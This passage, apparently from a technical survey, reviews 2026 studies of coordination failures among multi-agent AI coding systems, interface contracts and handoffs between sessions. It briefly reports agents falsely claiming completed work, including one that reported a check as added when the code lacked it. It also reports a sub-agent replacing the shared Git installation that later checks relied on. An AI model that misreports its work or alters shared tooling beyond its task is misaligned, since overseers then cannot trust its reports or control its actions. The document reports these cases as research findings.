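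The fourth class consists mostly of overwritten files. In one translation task, Codex's main agent wrote and built the program, and a sub-agent then replaced two of its files with versions written for a different layout. The main agent noticed, reconciled the two designs and passed the official test. In a more unusual case, a sub-agent replaced the computer's shared copy of Git, so later checks in the same run used the altered copy.

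The share of each class depends heavily on the product. Unbalanced workloads made up 39.8% of Claude Code's instances, while conflicting writes made up 62.9% of Codex's. The overall shares would therefore change with a different mix of products.

Such lists age quickly, as an earlier one shows. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play roles in a software company. The systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. The paper's taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories: specification issues (42%), misalignment between agents (37%) and task verification (21%). Many of the modes are failures to keep track of a conversation, such as repeating steps, forgetting the history or not knowing when to stop. The 2026 list includes more failures involving deadlines and overwritten files,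 partly because newer agents work in parallel on real files. Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not fix failures of organisation. The 2026 results fit that prediction, although the two studies' shares are not comparable.

### Hidden failures and the effect of deadlines

Many of these 804 coordination failures left no fault in the final program, and the annotators did not record which faults the agents' own checks had missed. The share of hidden failures is therefore unknown, but the published patterns are enough to sort the failures roughly.

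Incomplete instructions, missing interface agreements, unverified claims of completion, and changes merged after the last check lead most directly to hidden failures. Together, these four patterns account for 53 instances, or 7%. Overwritten files and contaminated environments can cause either hidden or visible failures. A lost file usually stops the build, whereas an older version of a function may run without an error. Including all instances of these problems brings the total to 40%. Even the 7% includes mismatches that somebody caught, such as the one in python-fsutil. But the annotators could not have found a disagreement that no test exercised, so the five instances of missing interface agreements do not show that interface faults are rare.

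Time limits probably caused many of the visible failures. The two most common patterns, using up the time budget on too many sub-agents (154 instances) and stopping sub-agents before they had finished (128), make up 35% of the total. Seven smaller patterns, such as investigating at length before writing any code or repeating stalled work, also mostly involve wasting time or running out of it. Including them brings the share to about half. A longer limit would not prevent all of these failures, because a main agent that assumes the wrong deadline can misjudge a longer one too.

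*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* allows a partial check on the effect of the time limit, because its ordinary runs could last up to four hours. Sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn tasks, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. On ten ProgramBench tasks, Claude Code with the newer Opus 5.5 passed 90.7% of the tests alone and 95.5% with sub-agents. In Li and colleagues' runs on that benchmark, which averaged 39 minutes, Claude Code passed 1.8% alone and 0.5% with sub-agents. The models and tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the short limit lowered the scores in both modes. Given more time, delegation seems to avoid heavy losses but not to produce large gains.

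Some failures that remain with more time are interface faults. In one of the study's longer runs, the main agent rebuilt the core of an interpreter for the Lua programming language and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of running functions, but no agent had provided it. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and the missing access accounted for 69 of them. The single agent had four hours and the team had two, so time may have played some part.

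Other faults came from editing code that many features depended on. While rebuilding a compiler, a main agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, but every import line in the compiler's input contains such a string. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and all passed. Single agents also cause such faults. Edits of this kind caused 15 of the 22 breakages that the researchers could explain in multi-agent runs, and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs. Only six of the 15 in multi-agent runs involved a sub-agent's code.

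### When splitting helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which sub-agents had produced a better or faster result, and found three recurring conditions.

In the first, sub-agents did complementary work and the main agent integrated it. When Kimi Code rebuilt justext, a text-extraction library, the main agent wrote the core algorithm while eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks. This took 468 seconds, compared with 734 for a single agent, and both versions passed all the tests.

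The second condition was that agents tried different solutions to the same problem. Codex and one of its sub-agents each rebuilt a game environment called Halite. Codex then combined the sub-agent's maps with its own code for communicating with players. The combined version passed 292 of 391 tests, while the version written by a single agent did not build.

The third was independent validation. In a set of computer-security exercises, a sub-agent working on cryptography found a mathematical requirement that the main agent needed for its recovery algorithm, early enough for the main agent to use it. The program passed every check, while the single agent's version failed.

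The researchers chose these pairs because they had good outcomes, so the examples show how splitting can help but not how often it helps under the same conditions. Only complementary work divides the program. Alternative attempts and independent checks don't need an interface between two agents' code unless the main agent combines the attempts, as it did with Halite.

Much of the benefit may come from this extra checking. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* counted 331 sub-agents in one round of 30 ProgramBench runs, and only two of them wrote any of the program's code. On 16 hard tasks, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 percentage points. A one-sentence instruction to a single agent to start by probing the original program raised the score by 6.7 points, at much lower cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the instruction brought no gain and sub-agents added only 2.8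 points, possibly because that model already checks its work for longer. A team that wants better checking can therefore ask for it without dividing the code.

### Choosing boundaries, owners and an assembler

The following procedure combines these findings with Parnas's rule. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Decide whether to split at all. A short fix should stay with one agent, and so should a program in which almost every file depends on every other. Splitting also fails when all the workers face the same obstacle. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents* recalls that Carlini's sixteen agents all ran into the same bug while trying to start the Linux kernel, so the extra agents were no help. It is better to decide this in advance than to switch halfway. Geng and Neubig found that running a single agent first and a team afterwards nearly added up the two costs, while the score barely improved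 on the team's own.

2. List the decisions that may change or that several parts would otherwise have to guess. For the shop, these include the unit of money, the rounding rule and the response to a declined card. Give each decision to one module, and have the others call that module instead of repeating the decision.

3. For each proposed task, write down which files it reads, which it writes and what it assumes. UT Austin treats two tasks as independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. The price and checkout tasks could pass this test, since neither agent opened the other's file. The list of assumptions is what would bring the two units to light, and with them the kind of coupling that the slides warn about.

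4. Draw the links between tasks and move the boundaries to cut as few strong ones as possible. If two tasks need constant agreement, give both to one agent. Instructions to an agent in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise tell it to keep tightly coupled work for itself and to split code only where the sub-agents would write to separate parts. A module that many others use should come first, so that later agents can read the real code.

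5. Name an owner for every requirement and every link. A list of modules is not enough, because the Lua team had owners for the core and all nine libraries but none for the connection between them. Check the assignments against the original request, line by line. This would have exposed the missing core module in verifiers and the unassigned file in minitorch.

6. Appoint one assembler, either an agent or a person, before the work begins. The assembler alone edits shared files, collects each result as it arrives and takes over or reassigns work that fails. Every worker needs to know the real deadline, and the assembler needs some of the time for joining and running the whole program. In the shop, that means connecting the real price module to the real checkout and checking what a customer pays for a mug.

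## Fixing the interfaces between agents

Agents working on either side of a project boundary need the same facts about what crosses it. An interface contract is a written or machine-checked statement of these facts that both sides must follow. Without one, agents have to exchange messages, read each other's code or guess. Several experiments from 2026 compare these options by giving two or more agents work that has to fit together.

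### Two agents with separate requests

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied a situation common in large companies, where two developers each send an agent to change the same repository and neither agent is told about the other's request. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests for 11 open-source projects. The first request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks. The researchers wrote the second request for 27 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it for the other 128. The same model then rejected pairs that read like two halves of one job, and a person reviewed the rest.

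In the 70 "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code must share an interface. One pair concerns Vuls, a program that checks devices against databases of known security holes. The first agent must make Vuls recognise a type of network switch and output a standard name for the hardware. The second must use that name to choose the right names for the switch's software. A hidden integration test feeds in one switch and checks the full list of names. The researchers kept a pair only if its integration test failed with either reference solution alone and passed with both.

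In the 85 "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same piece of code. The name is a little misleading, since one program can satisfy both. In a pair from Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, one request rewrites the body of a function that checks whether a name is valid. The other adds an option that lets the function accept names containing dots. The researchers kept such a pair only if the original code failed both sets of tests and each reference solution passed its own. Pasting the two solutions together or merging them with Git also had to fail, while a reconciled version had to pass.

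Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs, 35 complementary and 50 contradictory. When agents worked in parallel, the researchers combined the agents' edits in three ways, one of which used a small model to resolve merge conflicts. They counted a success if any of the three combined versions passed the joint tests.

| Arrangement | Complementary pairs solved | Contradictory pairs solved |
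|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| A main agent with both requests and two sub-agents | 77% | 58% |
| One handoff, with the second agent continuing from the first one's code | 77% | 54% |
| Two parallel agents, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| The same, but each knows that the other exists | 60% | 26% |
| The same, with messages through a shared file | 63% | 20% |
| The same, with messages at set points in the work | 71% | 22% |
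| Parallel agents with messages and a copy of each other's request | 83% | 56% |

The drop from one agent to two unaware agents is statistically significant for both kinds of pair. The gain from a handoff is significant only for the contradictory pairs, but the complementary sample is small. Three open-weight models, each run in two harnesses on all 155 pairs, give clearer evidence. A handoff raised their average success on complementary pairs from 53% to 71%, and the gain was significant for all six combinations of model and harness. The handoff used about as many tokens as parallel work, but the second agent has to wait for the first.

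Passing separate tests did not reliably show that the agents' code would work together. In one variation, the researchers gave each parallel agent the tests for its own request. On the contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed those tests 98% of the time, but the combined code passed only 38% of the time. A single agent given both requests and both sets of tests reached 98%.

Mediratta and colleagues also read every failed run of the parallel Opus agents. In 53% of the complementary failures, the edits merged cleanly but had mismatched names, data shapes or function signatures (a function's inputs and output). For example, a lookup function might return a list when the code that calls it expects a dictionary, which stores each value under a key. The benchmark's integration test caught these faults, but the agents did not have it. A team that relied on Git and separate tests for each request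 could accept the same code without noticing the faults.

Contradictory failures were easier to notice. In 58% of them, each agent's code passed the tests for its own request but no combination passed the joint tests, and 98% of those cases produced a merge conflict. In the remaining failures, at least one agent's code failed its own tests. Complementary work succeeded more often, but its failures were more likely to stay hidden. If the 53% share also holds for the unaware agents alone, about 23% of their complementary runs merged cleanly but contained an interface fault.

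These rates do not apply to ordinary projects, because the researchers selected pairs that needed coordination. Some failures also had causes other than poor coordination. The single agent failed 14% of the complementary pairs when it could not see the hidden tests and none when it could, so it had sometimes chosen a reasonable design that the tests did not accept.

### Why messages helped so little

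Letting the agents talk brought only small gains for Opus. In the best messaging arrangement, each agent had its own inbox and was told to synchronise at set points. These agents solved 77% of the complementary pairs and 32% of the contradictory ones. Only the result on contradictory pairs was significantly better than for unaware agents, and on those pairs the arrangement cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent.

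The agents mostly wrote about the right things but read their messages late. They discussed the shared code in 88% of conversations on contradictory pairs and 76% of those on complementary pairs, according to labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 5. In 59% and 74% respectively, they agreed on specific names, data shapes or who would edit what. An agent had to run a command to see new messages, and most did so only at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21 to 23% before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

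Agreement did not always help either. On contradictory pairs, 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict, because both agents edited the same function, sometimes to carry out the same agreed design. Agreement seems to have been more useful on complementary pairs, where 75% of runs with a concrete agreement passed, compared with 57% of runs without one. Agents may also find it easier to agree on easy pairs, so the agreement may not have caused the whole difference.

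The agents did much better when each could read the other's request. When the requests contradicted each other, the agents assigned the disputed code to one agent in 85% of their conversations, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with a named owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which amounts to using a single agent.

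*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) had already found that messages between agents did little to improve success. The benchmark gave pairs of agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature, and the two features were compatible but often touched the same code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent building both features.

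In CooperBench, messages appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt, so an agent could not forget to check for them. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, yet they succeeded no more often than agents that could not communicate. Reading messages too late therefore cannot be the only reason agents fail to coordinate, at least for those older models.

Messages did reduce merge conflicts. Runs that opened with a plan had a conflict rate of 29.4%, compared with 51.5% for the others. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents used messages to settle where each would edit, but often not what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed the parameter values their code should use. The price and checkout agents could make the same mistake if they agreed to work in separate files but never discussed whether prices were in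 cents. Since conflicts fell but success did not rise, messages probably turned some visible failures into hidden ones.

The researchers reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a cause:

- **Expectation (21 runs).** One agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work would not exist. In one run, an agent heard exactly where its partner would insert a shared variable and then wrote code that ignored it.
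- **Commitment (16 runs).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner worked in a separate copy and could not verify the report.
- **Communication (13 runs).** The agents never exchanged the information they needed. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer.

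A small trial with 46 tasks suggests that the problem gets worse as more agents are added. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every pair of agents had to agree, and each pair did so independently 68.6% of the time, success would have fallen faster, to about 32% with three agents and 10% with four.

### How much detail the agents need

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested written descriptions instead of messages, using 51 Python classes, each a set of functions that share stored data. Two agents using Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of a class's functions without communicating, and a script joined the halves. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class. Chacón Sartori removed detail from the description in steps and measured the average share of tests the code passed.

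| Description given to the agents | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full text with examples, naming the data structures | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| The same without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified text, without data structures or unusual cases | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing detail lowered the scores of both the single agent and the pair by about 33 percentage points. With a full description, two agents did slightly better than one agent that had only signatures. The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results over three repetitions.

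The gap between one agent and two is harder to interpret, because the experiment was designed to make the two agents disagree. Chacón Sartori told one of them always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries. The single agent had no such instruction and could also see the constructor (the code that sets up the shared data), which Chacón Sartori hid from the pair.

A follow-up with 50 classes separated some of these effects. With the constructor visible to everyone, two agents still scored 15.7 points lower than a single agent. Hiding the constructor lowered the single agent's score by 11.2 points and the pair's by 15.3. Chacón Sartori concludes that the gap is not an artefact of the opposing instructions. But the paired agents still had those instructions in the follow-up, so the results cannot show how large the gap would be without them.

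The same paper tested whether finding a disagreement helps to repair it. A program compared the structure of the two agents' code without running it. When the agents had only signatures, the program flagged 30 classes, of which 29 had failed, but it missed another 14 failures. For instance, it could not detect when both agents used dictionaries but gave the keys different names.

A third agent then tried to merge halves that the first two had written from signatures alone. It scored 52.7% whether or not it received the list of conflicts. From that list, it could learn that one half used a list and the other a dictionary, but not which was right. Given the full description but no conflict list, it scored 88.9%, about the same as a single agent (88.3%). Adding the conflict list to the full description lowered the score to 82.3%. With the full description, the merging agent could have rewritten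 the class, so its high score may be weak evidence that it can merge code. It would take less work to give the description to the agents that write the code.

### Checking code against the agreement

A description helps only if the code follows it. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the checking from the agents to the harness. A leader divides a project into modules for several workers. The workers publish records in a fixed format and cannot send each other free-form messages. These records include one contract per module, which lists the module's functions, their inputs and outputs, and the fields of any shared data.

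The harness uses each contract in three ways:

1. It generates an empty version of the module with the agreed names and inputs, so other workers can write code that refers to it before the real module exists.
2. When a worker submits the real module, the harness compares the code with the latest contract and rejects it if it finds a definite mismatch.
3. When a worker changes a contract, the harness looks up which other workers use the changed item. They cannot finish until they have read the new version.

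The last step matters because changes to shared code are risky for teams. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* found that edits that broke shared code caused more test failures in multi-agent runs than in single-agent runs. AECP makes the affected workers read the new contract but leaves them to adapt their own code.

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks in which agents build a Python project from a written description. Every team had three workers. On average, AECP passed 52.1% of the tests and a single agent passed 47.1%. Judging by the relative gains they report, a team using free-form messages passed about 41%, and a team whose manager merged separate copies about 48%. AECP used 46% more tokens than the single agent. On the easiest tasks of one benchmark, the single agent scored highest and was also the cheapest.

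With Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, the harness rejected 16% of submissions, and in 54% of tasks at least one submission broke its contract. In 62% of tasks, a worker changed an interface that another worker depended on, so an agreement made at the start would often have gone out of date.

It is unclear how much of the higher score comes from the contracts, because AECP also has workers record general findings about the code, which the harness shows to others when they open the relevant files. The researchers measured the separate effect of contracts on token use, which fell by 13% when contracts were added.

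The check also covers only what the harness can establish by reading the code. It compares names, inputs, declared types and fields, and leaves undecided any property that depends on running the program. A contract that declares the mug's price as an integer would accept both 1999 cents and 20 dollars. The generated module wouldn't show which unit is correct either, because its functions only raise an error when called. To test a purchase, the checkout agent would still have to write a stand-in that returns a price, and could again assume dollars.

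### Why the counts of missing contracts differ

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who classified only five of their 804 coordination failures (0.6%) as missing interface contracts. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher share for a related problem, even though it did not divide the work between agents. In each of its 171 tasks, one agent had to change two or more repositories together, and the tests passed only if every repository changed. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of the tasks, and incompatibility between the repositories was the main cause of 44.2% of its failures.

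| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Missing contracts between agents | 804 coordination failures of all kinds | 0.6% |
| Mediratta and colleagues | Clean merges that disagree on a name, signature or data shape | Failed parallel runs on complementary pairs | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Incompatible interfaces, protocols or files as the main cause | Failed runs of GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.2% |

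The first difference is in the tasks. ParallACT and CrossSWE include only tasks in which separate pieces of code must fit together. But many of the sub-agents Li and colleagues studied did work that shared no interface, and the 804 failures also include missed deadlines and overwritten files.

A main agent that has read the whole request can describe the shared interface in each sub-agent's assignment. Kimi Code did this when it rebuilt seqtk. The ParallACT results suggest that this helps. With a main agent that knew both requests, Opus solved 77% of complementary pairs and 58% of contradictory ones, not significantly fewer than a single agent did. The open-weight models lost more, falling from 72% to 59% and from 60% to 46%.

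A missing contract is only one possible cause of a fault such as a mismatched name. Li and colleagues have a separate label for incomplete assignments, which might apply instead if the main agent leaves out that amounts are in cents. Perry and Stieg similarly recorded a fault's type separately from its cause, such as omitted requirements.

The CrossSWE figure includes failures to compile or build, which are visible, so it doesn't count only hidden faults. It still shows that interface faults can occur when one agent has access to both sides. A contract can therefore help a single agent too, especially one that works over several sessions.

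### A contract for the price of a mug

The contract below covers the boundary between the shop's price and checkout modules. The last column concerns the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. This column assumes a strict language such as Rust. In Python, a separate type-checking tool can do some of the same checks.

| Clause | Agreement | What a compiler can check |
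|---|---|---|
| Call | `get_price(product_id)` returns the price of one item, after discounts and before tax and delivery. | The function's name and input, but not whether the price includes tax |
| Type | The price is a whole number, zero or more, with its own type, `Cents`. Both modules use the same definition of `Cents`. | All of it |
| Unit | The number is in US cents. A $19.99 mug has the price 1999. | Whether both sides use `Cents`, but not whether the number inside is right |
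| Rounding | The price module rounds each item to the nearest cent after any discount, with half a cent rounded up. Checkout multiplies by the quantity and does not round again. | None of it |
| Missing values | A product without a price returns `NoPrice`, never 0. Zero means that the product is free. Checkout refuses to sell a product that has no price. | Whether checkout handles `NoPrice`, but not whether it refuses the sale |
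| Errors | An unknown product returns `UnknownProduct`. If the price database does not answer within two seconds, the result is `PriceUnavailable`. Checkout charges nothing in either case. | Whether checkout handles each error, but not the time limit or the charge |
| Side effects and order | Reading a price changes nothing. Checkout reads the price again just before charging the card. | Little of it in most languages |
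| Version | This is version 1. Any change to the clauses above creates a new version, and each module states the version it was written for. | None by itself, but a build script can compare the version numbers |
| Owner | The price agent maintains the contract. The checkout agent must confirm a change before it takes effect. | None, but the repository can require both approvals |

Separate types for cents and dollars are the most useful defence against the original fault. If the price module returns `Cents` and the checkout module takes `Dollars`, the program does not build, so the mismatch is visible. But a price agent working in dollars can still label the number 20 as `Cents` when it creates the value, and the type check will not catch that mistake.

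The clauses on missing values and errors have a similar limit. A Rust compiler can stop the checkout agent from using a price without handling the case where it is missing. But the agent can satisfy the compiler with code that charges nothing and ships the mug, or with a shortcut that crashes the program when there is no price.

Rounding rules need worked examples that both agents can run as tests. At half price, a $19.99 mug costs 999.5 cents, which the contract rounds to 1000, so two mugs cost $20.00. A checkout module that adds the unrounded prices first would charge $19.99. Both totals look reasonable, and the code compiles either way.

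The main agent should put the type definitions and examples in the repository before the others start, and include the full contract in both assignments. The version clause matters when something changes. For example, if the shop starts selling in Japanese yen, which has no cents in everyday use, the price agent has to propose version 2 with a currency field. A build script can then reject a checkout module written for version 1 before it charges anyone in the wrong currency.

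## Handing work from one agent or session to the next

An interface contract records what two modules must agree on, but it leaves out most of what an agent learns while writing one of them. A handoff transfers work and knowledge from one agent or session to the next. Handoffs happen at every compaction, at the start of every new session, and whenever a main agent briefs a sub-agent. Each time, the next agent can read all the code but receives only some of the reasoning behind it.

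### What a handoff loses

Suppose an agent writes the shop's price module in one session and the work continues in another. In the first session, the agent learned several things that the code does not show.

| What the first session knew | What the code shows | What the next session may do |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for a decision: prices are whole cents because fractions of a dollar caused rounding errors | Whole numbers, without the reason | Switch to dollars to match another module |
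| A rejected approach: storing recent prices for speed made customers see expired discounts | Nothing | Try the same approach again |
| An unstated constraint: the user mentioned in passing that the accountants need prices before tax | Prices before tax, which may look like an oversight | Add the tax |
| A known defect: the module treats a free gift, with a price of 0, as having no price | Code that looks finished | Build a free-sample feature on the defect |

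Compaction loses such facts in stages. First, a model writes the summary and keeps whatever seems important at the time. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent may later need something else, and that summarising adds new errors when the agent has little room left to find them. The original conversation then leaves the context window. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), coding agents often have to rediscover what they had learned just before the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary along with the newer work, which loses more information. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must remember a growing series of coin tosses. A summary of fixed length must eventually omit some of the results.

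An agent may not notice what a summary leaves out. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that when a summary is mostly correct, the model treats it as complete and does not reopen the documentation or code. A new session with hardly any notes may be safer in this respect, since it has to read the code before it can do anything.

Missing facts probably don't explain the whole problem either. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studied agents that could look up their earlier observations, and found that summaries still misled them. At moderate context limits, discarding the oldest messages worked about as well as summarising them. The experiments could not fully separate the effects of omitted information, a distorted account of progress, and poor use of a correct summary.

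### How a guess becomes a fact

A summary can also add information. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) found that 21 of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems call for decisions or next steps. To supply these, the model has to infer where the work should go, and the agent that continues from the summary cannot tell these inferences from observed facts.

Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated applications and users. They used another model to check whether each entry had a source in the applications' output or in the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers lacked a source, compared with 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of to-do items. The last figure overstates how many to-do items were invented, because the user's original instructions did not count as a source, even for items that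 repeated them accurately.

The researchers then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the applications' output and three contradicted it. In one run, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend had not asked for.

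Agents also follow summaries in successful runs, so this count does not prove that unsupported entries cause failures. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Min and Chen automatically deleted unsupported entries. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. These were office and application tasks, so the effect on programming could differ.

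Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and the model usually wrote new ones. In programming, however, such a guess can outlast the summary because the agent writes code based on it. Suppose a summary of the shop project lists "checkout expects dollars", although nobody has checked. The next session changes the price module to return 19.99. A third session then reads the module and finds dollars, which looks like good evidence for the original guess.

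### Continuing from agent-written code

Two studies measured the effect of inherited code by giving an agent the same task twice, once on top of agent-written code and once on top of human-written code.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from four programming benchmarks, deleted the bodies of selected functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the new code only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and did not already solve the benchmark's original task. The agent then attempted that task starting from its own code and, separately, from the human code.

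Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, attempted tasks from each benchmark. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, they succeeded less often when starting from agent-written code than from human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 454 cases, only one of the two starting points led to success, and 64% of those successes started from human-written code.

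Patel and colleagues found that changes in input checks and error handling predicted which version of the inherited code would lead to success, while the code's length and complexity did not. When the agent had changed these checks or error handling, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent's function might silently substitute a default value where the human version raised an error, and both versions would pass the existing tests if none covered that case. However, when a model acting as judge examined 262 cases more closely, it traced only 20.6% of the failures to the changed behaviour and found 74.4% to be unrelated to it.

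Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents through longer sequences of tasks. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 three-task sequences from 50 Python projects. Every task starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. The agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code with its own earlier changes and once from code with the developers' changes. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts in total.

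| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | New task solved and all earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's code | Difference in new tasks solved, whatever the earlier tests show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

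In 68% of the pairs, the agent's earlier work already failed tests from a previous task. Agents almost never repaired these failures, but the benchmark hides the tests, so they could not see what they had broken. Part of the 14-point gap in the first row comes from the scoring, which counts a failure left over from an earlier task against the next one. Starting from code that already failed earlier tests also accounts for about nine tenths of the 5.6-point gap in new tasks solved. When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the remaining difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

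In one sequence of tasks, an agent copied a defect from its own earlier code. It was working on the unidiff library and had to add a function that reads a set of changes from text. It split the text into lines in a way that removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent found its earlier code, copied the faulty method and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, the same agent solved the second task.

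CodeThread found a gap for code that passes its tests, but SWE-Maintain found none. One reason may be that CodeThread's second task depends directly on the functions the agent rewrote, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain are independent of the earlier ones. SWE-Maintain's projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, while CodeThread's largest drop came on a benchmark with bigger edits across several files. CodeThread may also have discarded some of the agents' best work by excluding code that already solved the second task. The studies also used different models, and neither tested these explanations.

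Even so, both found that wrong or altered behaviour predicts later trouble better than untidiness does. To prove that broken behaviour causes the gap, someone would need to repair the failing code and run the later tasks again.

### Finding the relevant code and following the project's rules

A new session also has to find out which parts of the program its task affects. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 100 tasks in software systems averaging 2.4 million lines of code. Each task gives the agent a proposal of about 5,000 words, written by the project's community, that describes a new feature and its general design. The agent has to work out which files to change. The best of 28 combinations of model and harness solved 14% of the tasks.

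The agents often changed only part of what needed changing. Excluding one combination that frequently ran out of time, they edited between 36.9% and 65.0% of the existing files that the human developers had edited. They opened between 46.4% and 86.4% of these files, so they missed some entirely and read others without changing them. A different design may not need all the same files, but the researchers attributed about a third of the failures to solutions that reached some of the necessary modules and missed others. These omissions are easy to overlook because an unchanged module still passes its own tests.

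Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the functions, both taken from the developers' solution. The share of tasks solved rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Code with Opus 5, from 3% to 25% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1% to 17% for a third agent. This information resembles an unusually good handoff note, since a real predecessor could not copy from the finished solution. Even with this help, the best agent failed about two thirds of the tasks.

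Large projects also have structural rules, such as which module may read the database. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents write the server side of web applications under a growing number of such rules, while the required behaviour stayed the same. The share of behavioural checks that the more capable agents passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the loosest version of the tasks to the strictest. The most common root causes were faults in the code that handles data, such as wrongly composed database queries.

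The experiment did not involve handoffs, but it suggests that a long list of rules in a note is a weak safeguard. An agent may break a rule, or follow it but write code that behaves incorrectly. Behavioural tests catch only the second mistake, so Dente and colleagues also checked the code's structure automatically. For example, if a session working on the shop bypasses the price module and reads prices straight from the database, a customer may still pay the right amount until somebody changes how the database stores prices.

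### Which information matters, and whether agents can combine it

In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a handoff matter most in MetaGPT, whose agents pass one another requirements, designs and other documents before writing code. They took problems that MetaGPT had solved, inserted plausible errors into these documents and checked whether the final program still worked. They distinguished 12 kinds of information and altered them alone and in combination.

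The problem statement and the data structure definitions ranked among the five most important kinds of information in all 12 pairings of model and problem set. The file list and the notes on shared knowledge never ranked in the top five. This probably reflects the experiment's small programming problems, since a file list helped a great deal in LoLBench's large systems.

Some errors did damage only in combination. For example, in 78.8% of the damaging combinations that included the choice of programming language, the program failed only when the researchers altered something else too. Two notes can therefore each look reasonable and still be incompatible, which a reader who checks each one separately would miss.

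Lyu and colleagues also examined 100 of MetaGPT's failures and traced 83 to flawed documents. Correcting the documents by hand fixed 78 of the 83. In a separate test, clarifying the three most important kinds of information repaired 73.6% of failed cases, compared with 27.8% for three kinds chosen at random. Most of these experiments used older models such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may recover from more of these errors by themselves.

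An agent may also need to combine facts that several others hold. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 agents, which had to communicate to find the answer. The best of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged a 36.9% success rate. On the hardest group of problems, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time when a single agent had all the data and 41% of the time when two agents each had half.

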